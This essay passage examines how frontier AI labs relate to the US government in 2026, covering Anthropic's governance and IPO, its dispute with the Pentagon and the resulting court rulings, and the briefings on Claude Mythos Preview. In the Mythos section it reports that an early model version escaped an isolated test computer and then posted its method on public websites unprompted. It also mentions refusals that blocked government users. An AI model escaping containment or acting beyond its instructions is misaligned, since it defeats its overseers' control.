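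The 2025 conditions may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the conditions. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not gone public.

### Two special shares at Anthropic

Anthropic's owners have less control over it than their money might suggest, because voting power depends on two special classes of stock with no claim on profits. Under the structure in its registration statement, one class lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have expertise in fields that include AI safety and national security. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general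 matters and lets them decide the election of the remaining directors.

Directors appointed by the trust have been a majority of the board since April 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston pointed out in a forum discussion. They could in principle insist that management tell the government about a dangerous model. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could also end the trust, according to a law paper discussed in Fortune.

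If the founders and the trust both agreed to cede control to the government, or both refused, ordinary shareholders who disagreed could sue but could not outvote them. A few people could therefore make either decision quickly and in secret. Their personal finances matter too, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge weakens the financial motive for keeping control, but not other motives, such as the belief that Anthropic would handle the technology better than the government would.

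The same arrangement could make it cheaper for the government to take control. Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government can seize private property if it pays just compensation, so taking all the shares would cost about $200 million, and taking a controlling 51% would cost $102 million. At Anthropic, the government might need to take only the two special holdings. They have no economic rights, so the compensation could be far below the company's market value, though probably not zero, because control itself has value.

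One of his scenarios is a company that has come most of the way to an especially dangerous technology. A government seizure of the company would be legally novel. Shareholders would sue, a court might demand approval from Congress, and engineers might leave. But a lab's leaders would know that a seizure was possible when they decided whether to come forward. They might offer the government access or a say to avoid losing control altogether.

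Someone else might also tell the government before the lab's leaders do. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) links the June export controls on two Anthropic models to Amazon, which reportedly took its own findings about the models to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and cloud suppliers, so even a partner with money at stake may go to the government before the lab does. But investors can report only on models they have access to.

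### What the owners would lose

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It was the largest stock market debut ever, according to *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026). The company raised about $119.5 billion, including a private placement, according to EconoTimes.

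Investors in Anthropic paid for the profits they expected from its current and future models, and the company owns little else that could justify the price. If Anthropic gave the government control of its best model, shareholders would keep their shares, but the government would decide whether the model earned them money. Alphabet's shareholders would lose a smaller part of their company because it also has advertising, cloud and video businesses, though Google increasingly builds those around its models too.

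An AI capable of research would be especially hard for a lab to give up. Mowshowitz writes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals without it. Officials who learned that a lab was close to recursive self-improvement might want to slow or restrict the work its valuation depended on. Directors could approve such a restriction for the public's benefit, but they would have to accept that a rival might take the lead in the meantime.

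The labs' long-term contracts make a pause even more expensive. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. If Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, it could also be put in default on others, have to repay its debt sooner and risk losing access to computing power.

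Anthropic has the cash to absorb a short interruption. Mowshowitz reports $131 billion on hand before the listing, and the new shares bring that to about $250 billion, a third of the smaller estimate of its commitments. Those payments are also spread over years. An 18-day restriction like the one on Fable 5 in June would not bankrupt the company, but an indefinite ban on selling its best models might. The government could reduce the financial damage by paying for the computing power itself, as it would presumably have to in a national project.

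Telling the government nothing is also risky. Anthropic told investors that its views on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and its employees' visa applications. The export controls could also return. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan 2026) lists possible nationalization and the dispute with the Pentagon as political risks for the company.

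Because the government can do a lab this much damage, the lab has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it, and concealing a decisive model would be a serious breach of trust if officials found out. But Anthropic tells investors that its political trouble came from speaking openly about AI's dangers, even though critics accuse the labs of using such warnings to sell shares. Lab leaders who expect hostile treatment from the government have another reason not to tell it about a decisive model.

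### Secrets in a listed company

A stock market listing also limits how secretly a lab can deal with the government. American securities rules require listed companies to report certain events promptly, usually within four business days, including a change of control and a major agreement outside the ordinary course of business. Companies don't have to publish every other material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) as soon as they learn it. A confidential briefing is not a reportable event, but a deal that gave the government control of Anthropic very probably would be.

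A listed lab could probably keep a briefing secret for a while, but its executives could not mislead investors. They could not, for example, tell the market that they knew of no threat to sales while negotiating limits on their main model. The lab would also have to disclose material facts when selling more stock, which a lab with Anthropic's commitments may well need to do. Employees who knew about the model could not lawfully trade on that knowledge, and a sudden ban on staff trading could itself reveal that something was happening.

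Securities rules have a national security exception, under which a company must leave information out of its filings if the government has properly classified it. The exception would help a lab most once officials were involved, because the executive order on classification requires that the information belong to the government, come from work for it or be under its control. A discovery that a lab made on its own would not qualify automatically, though a contract that brought the research under government control might change that.

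Before their first call to the government, the leaders could not be sure what they could keep from the market. If they feared a panic among investors, they might delay the call or ask officials to take enough control for the information to be classified. The disclosure rules could therefore push a lab towards more government involvement than it first intended.

### A public stake without public control

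In June 2026 several politicians proposed changing who owned the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a public fund would hold the shares, which would give Americans votes, board seats and dividends. Half of Anthropic would have been worth about $750 billion at its November valuation.

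President Trump spoke favourably of public stakes three days after the bill's announcement. He described a partnership in which Americans would benefit from the companies' success, and he thought this would make people like AI better. Lichtenberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that Trump's administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

Altman pitched Trump on government equity in AI companies in early 2025, as Ma (2026) recounts in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, citing the news site NOTUS. Senior officials then held preliminary talks with AI executives about companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns possibly going to American households as dividends. Altman made his pitch more than a year before Sanders announced his bill, so he was not simply trying to head it off,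 but the bill gave every lab a new reason to offer something milder.

Altman also asked to see Sanders, and they met for nearly an hour that week. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting*, report that Altman supported public equity but could not accept 50%. Sanders wanted that share so that the public would have decision-making power, and his staff said Altman did not commit to it. Altman was willing to share OpenAI's gains with the public, but nothing in the accounts suggests he offered to share authority over its models.

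Even a 50% stake would not give the government control of Anthropic. The founders' special share has 50.1% of the general votes, so a fund with half of the rest would have about 25%, and the trust would still choose most of the board. To gain control, the government would have to abolish or take over the special shares as well as buy stock. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, appoints the whole board with only about a quarter of the equity.

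Existing federal stakes vary just as widely. When the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The "golden share" it got in US Steel the same year carries no right to profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. An equivalent share in a frontier lab could require the government's consent before the lab trained or deployed certain models.

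Ordinary shares could still give the government some notice, because shareholders have limited rights to inspect company records and a public director would see board papers. But the government would also profit from the lab's growth. Officials who expected to pay dividends to voters might hesitate to stop a profitable model, even if their safety experts advised it.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to government ownership, warning that the government might use a central AI for surveillance and to enforce ideological conformity, as Ma reports. Lab leaders who shared that fear might prefer to sell the government a passive stake and keep officials out of decisions about their most powerful models.

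## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from the government and much of the economy. Anthropic had worked more closely with the American security agencies than most of its rivals had. The dispute is therefore relevant to any lab that is considering bringing in the government but might later want to set limits.

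### What the 2025 contracts bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The labs were to help the military build "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The office also hoped the companies would better understand national security needs.

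Anthropic was already working with the government before its dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued in August 2026 in one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute, gives the fullest public account of this work. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic let these users do things that ordinary customers could not, including some offensive cyber operations. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon also gave the company a top secret facility clearance so it could support classified projects.

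The labs brought in former officials too. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in 2024. Anthropic set up an advisory council of former senators and security officials in August 2025. A lab with such people and cleared staff would have little trouble finding the right official to brief about an alarming model, or a secure room for the briefing.

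The contracts mostly gave the Pentagon the use of finished models. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and Anthropic responded to their feedback. The court record doesn't describe any Pentagon right to see models still in development or any say in how Anthropic trained them. Separate agreements with the Commerce Department cover testing before release. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had such agreements by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore be one of a lab's largest public customers and still know nothing about the lab's best internal model.

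Anthropic knew little about what the Pentagon did with Claude. It could not see the military's prompts, nor could it alter a model or switch it off after delivery. Its usage policy for the Pentagon was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

### Two refusals

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the military and its contractors. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls this highly unusual language for a contract. But on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

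Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Dario Amodei explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department).

Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this kind of surveillance too.

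His objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models made too many mistakes to control them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. A better model might remove this objection, but it would strengthen his first one because it would also be better at surveillance.

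Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not contest, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

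These threats are hard to reconcile, as Judge Lin later observed. One treated Claude as too dangerous for the military to use, while the other treated it as too important for the military to do without. The Defense Production Act threat was still credible, because the limits in dispute were largely contractual, and Rozenshtein thought the government had a fair case when its demands concerned limits of that kind.

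### The designation and OpenAI's deal

Amodei said in a statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help during that time. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

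The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained to customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Two days earlier, Michael had written the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, in which he described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

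Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract, so most of the loss would have come from other customers, more than a hundred of whom contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief. The dispute did not spoil its stock market debut in November, but its leaders could not have known that in late February.

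OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February, within hours of the announcements, and described the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract permits use for all lawful purposes, the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI claimed to have protected three red lines. Two were the same as Anthropic's, and the third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

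The published wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract relies heavily on existing law. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the policy changed, the restriction might narrow. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The published passage gives the date of one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but it does not state this general rule as clearly as OpenAI does.

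OpenAI relies at least as much on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, with safety filters that the company controls and updates, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This seems likely for many weapons, although one with a dependable data link could in principle use a model running elsewhere.

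On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their contract. The new text bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had described this gap four days earlier. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and told officials they should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

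The Pentagon accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI that was close to the one it had punished Anthropic for demanding. It also gave OpenAI more technical influence over military use than Anthropic had, since OpenAI keeps running its own filters after delivery. If officials had mainly feared a supplier that could interfere with its product, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more. They may have trusted OpenAI more as a partner, or they may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public insistence on setting them.

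### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

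The second law is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government under this law by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In his view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, so the company's right to free speech was not at issue.

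Katsas relied partly on past incidents in which restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over its use in a military operation overseas. Lin had looked at similar evidence and thought it was weak. The refusals she described happened at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation came from a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object.

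On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

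For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. If the ruling stands, other labs have reason to worry, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and any of them might one day disagree with the Pentagon about a contract.

### Who should set the limits?

Many people who dislike how the administration treated Anthropic still think the Pentagon was right about the main question. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but neither they nor Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can remove Amodei.

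According to the court record, Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a military officer could take it to mean waiting for a company's permission during an attack.

Amodei conceded much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. They still disagreed about whether a company may sell a product with conditions attached. Ordinarily it may, and a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to end the contract, but a much weaker reason to order defence contractors to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

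The argument for deferring to elected officials is also weaker where the law has fallen behind the technology. Congress has never decided whether agencies may use AI to combine millions of purchased records. An official who does so because no law forbids it is not carrying out a decision that voters or their representatives have made.

The government's case would be stronger if Claude were a decisive capability. The Pentagon could replace Claude, at some cost, so Anthropic's conditions were the terms of one supplier among several. If only one lab had a decisive capability, the government could not go elsewhere, and the lab's conditions really would work as a veto over national policy.

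### Distrust of competence and of intentions

A lab's leaders might distrust the state because they doubt that officials understand AI well enough to handle it, or because they fear what officials would deliberately do with it. Amodei has expressed both concerns, and they lead to different decisions about when to bring the government in.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons belongs mainly to the first kind. On 15 January 2026 he wrote to Michael that Anthropic had based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise in running operations. He was concerned that the Pentagon would rely on Claude for something the model could not yet do safely. In an essay on AI policy, he makes the more general point that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions about complicated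 matters.

Amodei's fear of the state's intentions is clearest in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he published in January 2026, during the contract talks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its line "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". China was his main example, but he did not exempt democracies. He wrote that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He also counted AI companies among the dangers, so the essay hardly supports leaving such power with Anthropic.

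In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their deal "just straight up lies", and suggested that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The memo leaked, and he apologised for its tone.

OpenAI's leaders showed more trust, but they also had doubts. The company wrote on 28 February that the Pentagon clearly regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI still wanted to verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines, and within three days it had obtained a more explicit ban. Altman called the precedent set by Anthropic's punishment "extremely scary", a remark that is more credible because his company was benefiting from the dispute. He was worried about how the state had used its power over a supplier, which is a concern about its intentions.

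A lab that doubts officials' competence has a good reason to involve them early. Briefings, joint tests and engineers on loan would help officials understand the model, and these take time. If the lab instead fears what officials want, giving them more information does not help and may make things worse, because officials who understand exactly what a model can do are better able to misuse it. This fear also grows as models become more capable. Amodei was willing to supply Claude for nearly everything the military did in 2025, but he might hesitate much longer over a model that could give a president lasting power over domestic opponents.

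### Silence or an early call

Officials learned from the dispute that a supplier the military depended on might refuse it something. Hegseth had already tried to rule this out by contract in his January order, and the dispute gave his successors a reason to keep the clause and avoid relying on one lab. If officials heard of a decisive capability, they would probably ask early who could refuse to let them use it, and they might want control sooner than they would have before 2026.

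The labs learned that working closely with the government did not protect a company that set conditions. Anthropic had the clearance, the contract and two years of praise from government users. It warned at the time that the designation set a "dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The company won in California, but after the Washington ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop its products entirely.

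Within weeks of the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, before anyone outside the company could use it. It did so even though the dispute seemed to give labs a reason to tell the government as little as possible. This is only one case, and Anthropic had a lawsuit to win and a relationship to repair. But disclosure made sense given what the government had punished. The administration acted against Anthropic for refusing certain uses of a model it already had, and for doing so in public. Nobody punished a lab for disclosing too much. Hiding a dangerous model would have given officials a far stronger argument that Anthropic was untrustworthy than anything in Michael's memorandum.

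The episode therefore probably makes labs more likely to give notice early and settle disagreements in private. It also gives them a reason to keep more control of what they deliver. OpenAI's cloud-only contract, which keeps OpenAI's own filters and staff in place, leaves a lab better protected than Anthropic was after delivering a model it could neither observe nor recall.

A lab would be most tempted to stay silent if the government was sure to demand something the lab expected to refuse. Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If a lab had a decisive capability, excluding it would make little sense, and officials would be more likely to respond to a refusal by using the Defense Production Act or some other means of compulsion. The lab might still tell the government that the model existed, but withhold the weights until the two agreed on how officials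 could use them.

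## Claude Mythos Preview and the briefing of officials

In spring 2026, Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. At the time, Anthropic was suing the government over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. This is the first clear case of a lab giving such notice. The model was a very powerful hacking tool, and Anthropic knew about it before the government did. It was not a decisive capability, however, since Anthropic expected competitors to match it within months.

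### What the model could do

Most software contains flaws, and some of them let an attacker take over a computer. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Finding zero-days and writing exploits for them used to take skilled people a long time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model with the company's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software at the first attempt, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. The difference was much larger for exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. It was also the first model to complete a simulated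 attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

The model failed a similar simulation of industrial control systems, and the networks it broke into had weak security and no active defenders.

Anthropic also tried the model on software in everyday use and reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

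Some experts doubted that Mythos Preview was so exceptional. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) describes research by the security firm AISLE in which small, freely available models detected several of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. But the researchers had shown those models the faulty pieces of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole programs.

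The government's own tests suggest the danger was real. In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", citing the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later confirmed that testers had used the model to find weaknesses in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

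### From first use to first warning

Anthropic suspected during training that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its own systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, the day Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic its deadline. It isn't publicly known whether Amodei mentioned the new model.

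Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who stress-tests its models, tried Mythos Preview that month and was staggered by what it could do, according to the Bloomberg account excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. So by the end of February, at least one person at Anthropic had seen how dangerous the model was.

Anthropic took longer to notice some of the other risks, and admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first put them into internal use. In one test, a researcher told an early version to escape from an isolated computer and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The review before internal use had not revealed how serious such behaviour could be. This supports the view that labs learn much of what a model can do by using it.

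The public learned of the model in late March, when Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post through a misconfigured website. On 29 March Axios reported that the company was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. This is the earliest dated report of any warning, and it came 33 days after internal use began.

Anthropic has not published the date of its first briefing, so the gap could be a few days or about a month. Nolan, citing Axios, wrote on 10 April that the company had warned officials "at least a month ago", but the Axios report was then only 12 days old and did not say when the warnings began. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* quotes an Anthropic official as saying that bringing the government in early had been "a priority from the start", but it is unclear from the quote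 what "the start" refers to.

The system card mentions that unnamed "government organizations" tested the model before its release. Some of them may have been foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview in April, whereas Platformer reported at the launch that it was unclear whether the US government had accepted Anthropic's offer of help with testing. (Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

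### Officials catch up

Before announcing the model on 7 April, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the testing body CAISI. The briefings covered both attack and defence.

The White House stepped up its response within days of learning about the model, according to The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the newspaper that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met bank executives and encouraged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses.

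Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had once objected to OpenAI's countries plan, confirmed the briefings in mid-April. "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff," he said, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). He said Anthropic would also talk to the administration about its next models.

On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the government's other dealings with Anthropic. Both sides called the meeting productive. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that when reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea".

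Agencies had uneven access to Mythos Preview. By 21 April the National Security Agency was using it, even though the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing the model and the Treasury was negotiating for it. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that CISA, which Anthropic had briefed, did not have it. Axios could not establish why. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff since Trump returned to office, which may have slowed it down.

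Anthropic held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, and its executives briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that on 10 June technology leaders at the agencies still had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain and use Mythos. Many officials therefore knew about the model for weeks before their agencies could use it. The blacklisting and the government's indecision probably caused much of that delay.

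### Who got to use it

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing rather than selling it to the public. In this restricted programme, organisations look for flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers find them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

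A private company was therefore deciding who could defend themselves with one of the most powerful hacking tools ever made. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was most struck by how much everyone depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some security experts wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender could use it.

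Officials had some influence from early on. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic consulted US security agencies about the 40 or so additional organisations. In late April the White House told Anthropic it opposed a plan to add about 70 more, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* (Lowenkron and Anderson), officials worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint".

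Officials also had reason to worry about security, because a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Giving more organisations access would create more chances for a similar breach.

Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. The government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, apparently the same one, and Anthropic did so. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that they had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said the company revoked the access without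 any such threat.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with groups that included the US government. The number of new partners was twice that in the plan the White House had opposed in April. Officials had delayed the expansion but not stopped it, and they had approved most of the new partners.

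Anthropic began by offering the government notice and some access. It had already decided to withhold the model and chosen its main partners, so it did not ask officials to make those decisions in the early briefings. Once officials knew what Anthropic had, they wanted a part in deciding what happened to it. Within two months they had obtained a limited say over who could use the model, though they never had control over Anthropic's research. The National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos since April, was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its next model, in June.

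### Principle, need or interest

Clark presented the briefings as a matter of principle, saying that companies and the government had to find new ways to work together on technology that affected national security. Anthropic had also given up public sales of its best model, although its safety policy did not require this. *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial, praised Anthropic for withholding the model and briefing officials, calling this a "public-spirited process".

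Anthropic seems to have consulted the government about its next release too, as Clark had promised. It told Axios that officials had explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. But administration officials accused the company of failing to honour the June executive order that Mythos had helped to prompt.

If Anthropic acted on principle, it should have contacted officials soon after Carlini's discovery. A week or two to check the findings would be reasonable. A month's delay would be harder to explain, because foreign intelligence services might steal the model in the meantime and the government could not prepare for a danger it did not know about.

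Anthropic also needed help because it could not repair other people's software. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them was the slowest part of the work. Apple and Microsoft could patch their own products without the government. But officials could reach banks, power companies and water utilities that Anthropic had no dealings with, and only officials could secure the government's own networks. This explains why Anthropic briefed CISA, even though the agency did not get access at first.

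This motive would be much weaker for a model that was good at AI research, because such a model doesn't reveal flaws for outsiders to fix and the lab can benefit from it without anyone's help. Mythos Preview already had some of this ability. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company judged that the model could not compress two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. It published these findings in the system card, whereas the published accounts of the briefings mention only cybersecurity.

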